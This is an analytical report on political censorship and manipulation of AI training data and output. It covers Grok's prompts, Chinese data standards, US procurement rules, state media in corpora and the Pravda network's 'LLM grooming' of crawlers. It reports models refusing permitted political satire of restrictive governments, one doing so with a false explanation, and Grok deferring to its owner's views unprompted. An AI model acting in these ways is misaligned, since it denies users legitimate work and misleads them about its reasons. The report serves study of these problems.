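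To measure the shift, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A business version that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, so the slant came largely from the system prompt rather than the training corpus.

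Musk's role in each incident is less certain. Ball and Hackemann cite Grok's talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa as an example of deliberate realignment to his agenda, but The Decoder reports that an employee unilaterally inserted the instruction behind it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model also searched for Musk's posts without being instructed to, because when asked what it "thought", it inferred that it should agree with its owner. xAI changed the prompt to stop this.

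Most of the episode was manipulation, and none of it was censorship in the narrow sense, because Grok still answered the questions. It meets Ball and Hackemann's private-interest criterion fairly well, although the change was not completely hidden from users, since reporters could rerun the old prompts and compare the answers. If xAI had deleted documents from the corpus instead, reporters would have had no prompt to rerun. An owner dissatisfied with a prompt that moves a third of the answers the wrong way has an obvious motive to try deletion, though it would require another pretraining run.

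### A government buyer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments are also customers, and customers may ordinarily choose what to buy. In February 2026, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Amodei was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk and barred its products from defence work.

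In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*; TechSpot, *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*). In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case about a different legal basis for the designation.

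Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion had harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department acted only after the company refused the term. The third judge thought that the designation had no basis in statute, and so did not consider the question of speech. On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

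The disputed term concerned what the armed forces could do with Claude, not what the model tells the public. A government contract that required a supplier to delete disfavoured opinions from its training data would be much closer to censorship. Because pretraining is so expensive, the supplier might well sell the same model to everyone, and the public would then get the version the government had ordered.

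### The argument that all filtering is censorship

Some critics reject this sorting of cases. They argue that every filter rests on somebody's values and that suppressing text because of one's values is censorship, so every filter is censorship.

It is largely true that filtering rules reflect values, even a rule that keeps only English pages, but some reflect them much more than others. Moral judgement plays hardly any part in deleting a duplicate page but a large part in choosing "Antifa is anti-American" as a trigger phrase.

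The premise about suppression is ambiguous. Suppressing a text could mean leaving it out of one collection, which every filter does, but then everyone who compiles an anthology is a censor and the charge is no longer serious. It could also mean preventing people from finding the text, which is a serious charge, but most filters don't do that. The argument reaches an alarming conclusion about every filter only by switching from the first meaning to the second.

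The argument also assumes that two acts based on values cannot differ in any other important way. A teacher who gives an essay a low mark and a police officer who confiscates it have both judged the essay, but only the officer prevents others from reading it. The argument also proves too much, because leaving abuse in a corpus is a choice based on values as well. By the same reasoning, no developer could avoid censorship, and a ministry with a list of forbidden events would be doing nothing worse than a firm that removes spam.

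A weaker version of the charge of suppression survives these objections. A company can't defend a filter for hate or misinformation as a purely technical step, and it owes people reasons for it. The stronger charge also becomes more plausible as the number of companies falls and people depend more on their models.

### What US law says about pressure and editorial choice

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies. American law therefore follows the narrow sense of censorship, and courts have to decide when a private decision is really the government's.

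The leading recent case on official pressure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun ownership, alleged that she had met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging companies to review their ties with the NRA. The justices ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment.

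Officials may criticise opinions and try to persuade companies to drop them, but they may not coerce a company into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. An official's conduct is coercive if someone could reasonably understand it, in context, as a threat of government action. Courts look at the official's powers, what the official said and how the company reacted. An inducement can also be coercive, as the offer to Lloyd's was.

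By this reasoning, a regulator who offered to drop an investigation of an AI company if it deleted pro-gun websites from its corpus would probably be acting unlawfully. This could be difficult to prove, because a phone call about a private corpus might leave no trace, whereas the NRA had letters and a press release as evidence. A plaintiff who wins on the principle may also still get no remedy. An appeals court had earlier held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law wasn't clearly established, and it dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the references in an encyclopedia article on *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

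The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social-media platforms could remove or demote posts. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But its majority explained that the First Amendment protects a private body that compiles other people's speech into an expressive product of its own, such as a newspaper or a parade. This protection doesn't depend on how much the compiler leaves out, and a state may not override the compiler's choices in order to correct the balance of opinions.

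If a corpus is such a compilation, a state could not order a developer to restore the racist pamphlet or forbid it to remove the immigration essay. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that *Moody* protects the choice of training data. The difficulty is that hardly anyone reads a corpus, whereas people do read newspapers and watch parades. Developers use the corpus to produce a model, which then writes text that nobody at the company chose.

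Justice Barrett, who voted with the majority, raised a related doubt. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), she wrote that if people decide which messages to exclude and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even when the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform that hands control to an AI tool and asks it to remove "hateful" content. Cohere's four trigger phrases look like the protected kind of filter, because people wrote down the exact claims they wanted to exclude. A classifier trained on another model's hate labels looks more like the kind she doubted. If courts adopted Barrett's distinction, the most openly political filters might therefore have the strongest protection.

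Courts are also unsure whether a model's output is speech. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, an unsigned summary of the debate, reports that a judge in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI drew on Barrett's concurrence and doubted that such output reflected enough human choice. The parties then settled, and CJR, a journalism magazine, finds that the courts have given no definitive guidance. According to the same summary, the scholars Volokh, Lemley and Henderson rest protection mainly on users' rights to receive information, and only weakly on developers' choice of training data. Users' rights would be a good defence against a state that wanted text removed, but they give less support to a company that removes text itself.

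Mei (2026) objects that the Supreme Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of editors, and so risks losing sight of the democratic purpose of free speech. The Grok episode illustrates this worry, because a rule that prevents the state from interfering with a developer's filtering also protects an owner who imposes their politics on a model.

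The closest ruling on training data concerns a disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and why. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the state was indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing in the law showed "any plan to regulate or censor models". He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers compare products, but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse the ruling, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their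 training data?* (2026) found no decision ten days later.

Bernal did not have to decide whether a state could order a developer to add or delete documents. Even for a disclosure law, the wording may determine whether it survives in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advise legislators to ask for facts, not judgements. In 2024, the same appeals court blocked another California law, which made platforms report how they moderated categories chosen by the state, such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. A state therefore probably faces less legal risk if it asks a developer where its data came from and whether it was filtered than if it asks what the developer considers racist.

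## Government rules on training data and model output

China regulates training data directly. It limits how much forbidden content a source of training data may contain, and it tests the finished model's output. American courts have not yet ruled on whether the government may regulate training data directly. Since December 2025, the United States federal government has instead attached conditions about truth and ideology to its purchases of AI systems for its own staff.

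### How China screens training data

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to train on data from lawful sources. A company whose service could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

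The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the practical detail. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory, but regulators can use it when they register and test services, so a company that ignores it puts its registration at risk. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

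The standard sets out the following steps for training data:

1. Before collecting anything from a source, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not use the source.
2. After collecting the data, it checks another sample from each source against the same 5% limit.
3. It filters everything that remains, using keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods.
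4. An assessor can then check the result. People read at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must be clean.

The 5% limit and the duty to filter are in the main text. The figures in the fourth step come from an appendix marked "for reference".

The first two steps can remove far more than the forbidden content, because they can exclude a whole website over one subject. Google's C4 blocklist removed only the individual pages that contained a listed word. Suppose a foreign newspaper has 100,000 articles online, and 6,000 of them criticise the Chinese government in ways the standard forbids. The developer has to leave out the whole site, including 94,000 permitted articles on sport, cookery and other subjects. If only 4,000 articles were forbidden, the developer could collect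 the site and filter those out.

A great deal depends on what counts as a source. The standard's definition includes a domain name, a data supplier and an open dataset, but it doesn't specify which to use when more than one applies. A developer who treated all of Common Crawl as one source might well stay under the limit, since *Towards Safer Pretraining* classed only 4.1% of the crawl's pages as toxic, though by a different definition of harm, while a developer who checked each domain separately would exclude the newspaper.

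It also does not specify the size of the samples in the first two steps. If a developer reads 200 pages from a site where 4% of pages are forbidden, there is about an 18% chance that more than ten of the 200 will be forbidden, which would put an acceptable site over the 5% limit. A developer worried about the regulator has little reason to take a second sample that might clear the site.

Companies that use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, although the standard gives no ratio. The Chinese word for "foreign" here covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so much of the Chinese-language text that the mainland authorities don't control counts as foreign.

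### Political content beside discrimination and privacy

The standard's other appendix lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The 29 types in the first four groups define "illegal and unhealthy" information in training data, while all 31 apply to model output.

| Group | Types | Examples | Suggested keywords per type | Suggested test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography | 200 | 50 |
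| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | None set | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None set | 20 |

Developers anywhere would recognise much of this list. The racist pamphlet from the 1920s falls under ethnic hatred and discrimination, and many Western filters would catch it too. But the first group also covers harming the national image and undermining social stability, which could include an accurate report of a massacre or a failed policy. The last item in the group is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. A ban on ethnic hatred could pass the human-rights test for censorship, but a ban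 on harming the national image would fail because it protects the state from criticism.

Putting all these risks in one list makes political removals harder to see. A company can report that 98% of its data passed, and an outsider can't tell whether the rest failed for pornography or for political content. The standard's reference methods also call for classifiers that cover all 31 risks, so a company may use the same classifier to remove slurs and political dissent.

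### Keywords, test questions and required refusals

The appendix on assessment recommends that companies keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The minimums for each type of risk add up to only 2,500, so companies choose most of the words themselves. The standard doesn't name any forbidden events or people, or require companies to publish their lists. A company that can't be sure what officials will object to has a good reason to add too many words.

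Weekly updates matter most at run time, when a new keyword can block a subject soon after it enters the news. Adding a keyword after pretraining can't remove anything from the model's weights. The standard therefore requires models that run on a user's device to have a separate security module, which uses keywords or similar tools to check the output and receives updates when the device goes online.

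The company also tests its model's output. The appendix recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could draw out risky answers, updated monthly. The main text requires at least 90% of the model's output to be free of all 31 risks before any later screening. This allows many failures because the questions are meant to provoke them.

Under the rules, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and must answer all others. The appendix recommends testing this with at least 500 questions of each kind. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

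The second set has to cover subjects including China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by staying silent about politics. It has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image, which pushes the developer from censorship towards what Ball and Hackemann call manipulation. Deleting critical documents won't reliably produce suitable answers, so the developer also needs approved text. The state-built "mainstream values" corpus is meant to supply it, and could work much as added good examples do in alignment research.

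It is unclear how strictly Chinese officials apply these rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Truth and neutrality in American purchasing

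On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its output, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

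Because the order makes an exception for judgements that users can see, a developer may comply by disclosing a slant instead of removing it. The order is less neutral about which slants it targets. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes it as prohibiting "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the order's title names only one side's supposed bias.

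The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agency spending, gave agencies their instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to DEI.

The memorandum took effect for new purchases of language models on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It doesn't govern how agencies regulate AI that other people use.

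Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a guide for users, a channel for complaints, and a document known as a card that describes the model, system or data. An agency that wants more can ask about:

- training choices that affect factual accuracy;
- system prompts and content filters;
- tests for political bias;
- training that took place outside the United States;
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

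OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. OMB doesn't ask for the training corpus or tell anyone to delete documents from it. An agency may learn how a developer filtered its data, but it will mostly judge the model by its answers. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

### How agencies have applied the principles

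Agencies have turned the same two principles into quite different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its purchasing officers, contains one of the stricter versions. Under its terms, a vendor's model must not, by default, systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The executive order prohibits intentional bias, but this wording also covers unintended bias that a model picked up from its training text.

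Vendors must test for such bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. A tester might ask for one speech praising a Democratic tax plan and another praising a Republican one, then compare how willingly and how well the model writes each. If the department finds systematic bias, the vendor must fix it at its own expense. The vendor must also give notice of changes to training data sources that are likely to affect neutrality, as far as it knows of them and can disclose them. If the vendor fails to fix a problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The terms also apply to every subcontractor, but not yet to the contractors that manage and operate the department's facilities.

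The word "viewpoint" brings the clause's requirements of truth and neutrality into conflict. The pamphlet's claim that Italians are born criminals is a viewpoint, and a truthful model will disfavour it. The clause doesn't rank the two requirements, so a vendor has to guess which one an official will care about. A model can more easily meet both on disputed questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages, by describing the conflicting evidence.

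The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, instead softened its AI clause after companies objected. In August 2026, Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that critics of the draft, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, objected to its "unbiased AI principles", among other things. The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) found in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it dropped most uses of that term and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to give factual answers.

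The clause still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend the model's use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA adopted it as an exception to its existing rules, so a formal rulemaking still has to follow.

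The day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officers templates for enforcing the original principles. Harper reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the wording. A company selling one model to several agencies may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

### How the two systems differ

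| | China | US federal purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Companies selling language models to agencies |
| Stage of training | Choice of sources, filtering, post-training and output | Mainly output, with some disclosure about training |
| Criterion | 31 risks, including subversion and harm to the national image | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality |
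| Sanction | Trouble with registration, and possibly loss of the public market | Unpaid bills, suspension or loss of the contract |

A company that refuses to comply may have no lawful way to offer its model to the public in China, while in the United States it can keep selling the same model to everyone except the agencies that reject it. This is the most important difference between the two countries' rules. The Chinese rules also apply much earlier in training, when removal is hardest for users to notice or undo.

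The criteria have more in common than the table shows. Both governments require accuracy, although the Chinese standard measures it partly by "mainstream perception". Both also use terms that officials can interpret broadly. "Harming the national image" protects a government from criticism far more openly than "ideological dogmas" does, but developers can't tell from either phrase exactly which documents or answers would break the rule.

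### Whether a buyer's conditions are censorship

A government needs some criteria for choosing its tools. An agency that commissions a briefing on wages may insist on balance without censoring the author, and the same is true of a chatbot that answers its staff. OMB's memorandum does not restrict private use, and a vendor can often comply through run-time controls that affect only the agency's version, much as xAI ran Grok for businesses without the public version's instructions.

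The opposing argument is that the conditions will affect other users too, because a vendor is unlikely to pretrain a separate model for the government. The Department of Energy's clause mentions additional training as a possible remedy for inaccurate answers, and GSA's covers both training and configuration. Because the clauses are vague, a cautious vendor may go further than any official asked. It might, for example, remove material about discrimination from the corpus because the executive order singled out DEI, and users outside government would never know.

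This concern is reasonable, but it rests on a prediction about how vendors will behave. Comparing public models before and after their developers signed such contracts would help test that prediction, though a change in the answers wouldn't prove that the contract caused it, since developers alter their models for many reasons. As written, the purchasing terms mostly specify what the government wants to buy. They would come much closer to censorship if an agency rejected a separately configured version and insisted on changes to the public model, or used the contract to punish a company for its public model's output.

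The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, has made a proposal that would apply beyond government purchasing. In July 2026 it invited comments on a policy statement about companies that steer their models' output. According to the law firm BCLP, the proposal targets politically motivated steering, such as secretly training a model to distort its answers to factual questions. The argument is that customers expect accuracy, and a company deceives them if it secretly provides something else.

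EFF (2026), a digital-rights organisation, calls the proposal a viewpoint-based prior restraint, meaning that it restricts speech in advance based on the opinion expressed. It also argues that requiring disclaimers would compel companies to speak. These objections are stronger here than against the purchasing rules, because a company can decline a government contract but must follow consumer law. Still, punishing a company for a provable lie about its product would be much easier to defend than letting officials decide which answers are ideological distortions.

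### Whether models refuse to criticise restrictive governments

A government's speech rules may also affect models used by people in other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in March 2026. The Board's 20 experts review content decisions on Meta's platforms. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the study.

The researchers compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They sent seven requests about each target to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, making each request five times. They obtained 13,524 of the 14,000 possible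 responses.

All the requests were in English and came from Australia, and the models ran mainly on servers in the United States. The researchers turned off the hosting companies' additional safety filters. They used classifiers to label each response as a refusal or an answer, and these labels matched human judgements 97% of the time.

| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
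|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Satirise or justify violence against the authorities | 94% | 92% |

The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write critical material about restrictive places as about the others. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal (the chance of refusal divided by the chance of an answer) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the odds are clearly higher, but how much higher is uncertain. The estimate is imprecise despite thousands of responses because each group had only five places.

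Refusal rates differed widely between models. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of such requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Some of its refusals included the false explanation that it didn't make such material about any political leader.

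The refusal rates were the same, but the opinions differed. When the models answered, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. The models' recorded reasoning suggests an explanation for this apparent conflict. It mentioned risk in 57% of the answers advising against protest in restrictive places, compared with 12% in permissive ones. The answers may reflect the danger to protesters more than approval of the governments, although recorded reasoning isn't a reliable account of why a model gives an answer.

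### What may have caused the refusals

The study shows a pattern in the models' output, but the Oversight Board accepts that it can't identify the cause. Biased training data, post-training and deliberate company policy could all contribute. The models' training is a more likely cause than run-time controls, because the researchers had turned off the extra filters and used the same short system prompt throughout.

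The wording of the flyer request may also explain the refusals. The request began by saying there was a protest in the place concerned, so a model asked for a flyer against the Saudi government would reasonably infer that the user was in Saudi Arabia and could be imprisoned for it. The Board warns that someone organising a protest in Brisbane against events in China might get less help, but it did not test that request. The limerick requests are better evidence on this point because they mentioned no protest, and the models refused them less often than the flyer requests.

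Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so local law alone doesn't explain the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of the island's dispute with China.

The differences between companies suggest that the pattern comes from post-training. If ordinary web text were enough to produce it, Grok 4 Fast should probably have shown it too. The Board also suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and later alignment the more consistent ones. However, the companies don't publish their corpora, so they may have trained on quite different text. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) also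 mentions research on government influence through training text in languages other than English. This English-only study couldn't detect such influence.

DeepSeek's models come closest to showing the effect of a government's rules. Asked for opinions on China's leaders and institutions, DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 answers, all favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China but only 2% of those about Turkey. The models were running outside China without extra filters, so the slant was probably in their weights. One would expect this slant from the Chinese rules on training and output, but the results don't show whether DeepSeek filtered the training data, added approved text or later trained the model to give such answers. R1 came out before the new standard took effect, so the standard can't explain its slant, although the 2023 measures already applied.

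Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, contrasts the study with the FTC's proposal, whose examples of ideological distortion are nearly all hypothetical. The comparison is fair in that the Board took measurements. But it is too early to call the refusals censorship on behalf of foreign governments, because the models may simply be too cautious about users' safety. Testing a model before and after each stage of training would help to separate the causes, but for most of these models only the developer can do that.

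The Board recommends that companies publish government requests that affect any stage of a model's development, and tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped an answer. American purchasing rules provide for only part of this. Under OMB's memorandum, an agency may ask a vendor what it changed to satisfy a foreign government or a US state. The vendor has to tell only the agency, not the public, and the memorandum's questions don't cover changes made to satisfy the federal government.

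## Whether an unfiltered corpus is politically neutral

Political power shapes what people write online, so a corpus can favour a government even if the developer doesn't select documents for their politics. In many countries the government jails its critics and tells newspapers what to print, and a crawler copies the text that is left. A developer might leave political text unfiltered because a government or an owner can misuse a filter, but the corpus would then keep the effects of this censorship.

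In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this influence in six linked studies. They focused on China and on state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or directs, whichever outlet publishes it.

### Official text in Chinese training data

The team began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

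About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues describe 1.64%, the share of documents containing copied official text, as about 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia figure counts only pages hosted on its own site. They also searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, which allows a fairer comparison, and the ratio was still large, at about 12.

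Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching documents shared only some passages with an official article, probably because standard official phrases spread across ordinary websites. This text remained in CulturaX even after the corpus was cleaned and deduplicated.

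OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the team tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. They gave five models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The companies therefore very probably trained on text containing these phrases. But many of the phrases are slogans about "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which a model could have learned as easily from the machinery manufacturer's site as from a newspaper.

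### Which results show cause

Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data. The team used Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They further pretrained copies of it on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text, then gave all the copies the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with the original model's answers, so a score of 50% would mean no change.

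After a model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o rated its new answer as more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripting adds to it. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the copy trained on web text answered that it was.

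This is good evidence that state-coordinated media can cause a slant, but weaker evidence of how large the slant is in commercial models. Llama 2 started with relatively little Chinese training data, and it was trained on the new articles last, when training tends to have the most influence. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

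For commercial models, the team asked the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, which were translated into one language to hide the language of the question. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. The gap was wider for larger models, and the pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

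These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they can't establish that state media is the cause. Even without official direction, Chinese writers may write more favourably about their government than English-language writers do, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language.

The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in that language compared with English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The team ruled out one alternative explanation, that models are more positive in some languages whatever the topic, because the pattern didn't appear in questions about the United States or China. Their case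 is strong for China, where several kinds of evidence agree, but plausible and weaker for the other countries, because they didn't audit a corpus or run the training experiment for those.

The models in these tests were old by the time the paper appeared, so Messing, one of its authors, repeated the phrase test and the language comparisons on models from 2026. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. Every model still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages. The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases, but larger models memorise more of everything, so this doesn't mean they were trained on more state media. The rerun confirms the pattern in current models but adds no evidence about its cause.

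### How publishers and engineers change the balance

Governments are one influence on what a crawler finds. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used set of filtered web crawls, for pages from state media. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media and took ratings of editorial independence from the State Media Monitor database. Among English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

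That rise came mostly from the decline of independent public broadcasters, which fell from about 0.22% of English pages to about 0.01%. Controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% to about 0.18% over the same period, while state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change that began in 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers. Independent outlets did this far more often than controlled ones, which usually want as many readers as possible.

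Technical choices also affect how often a model sees state media. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on the more thoroughly deduplicated text did worse. As a result, 21 million English state-media articles appear 79 million times in total. Other long-lived pages are repeated too, so this may not raise state media's share, but it gives a model several chances to memorise the same article.

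Opponents of filtering can accept that web text is biased and still object that a filter adds the bias of one company, which may be harder to detect than biases from many sources. This is a good objection for English, where state media is a tiny part of the corpus and many governments, publishers and private writers compete. It's much weaker for a language in which one government controls most of the news. Leaving the data unfiltered can keep the developer's politics out of the corpus, but the politics of whoever shaped the text remain.

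### Websites built for machines to read

The Chinese government presumably wrote its newspaper scripts for people, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, seems to publish for AI systems. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI systems, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

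Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports an early test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of responses.

A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found little evidence of grooming. The researchers report in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* that chatbots made false claims in 5% of responses and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly to debunk them. The references were concentrated in "data voids", subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. NewsGuard deliberately chose stories from the network, so its figure doesn't show how often ordinary users meet such claims. The later study was small, so its lower figures are uncertain too.

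Grooming can also target data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately choose subjects on which searches find few legitimate sources.

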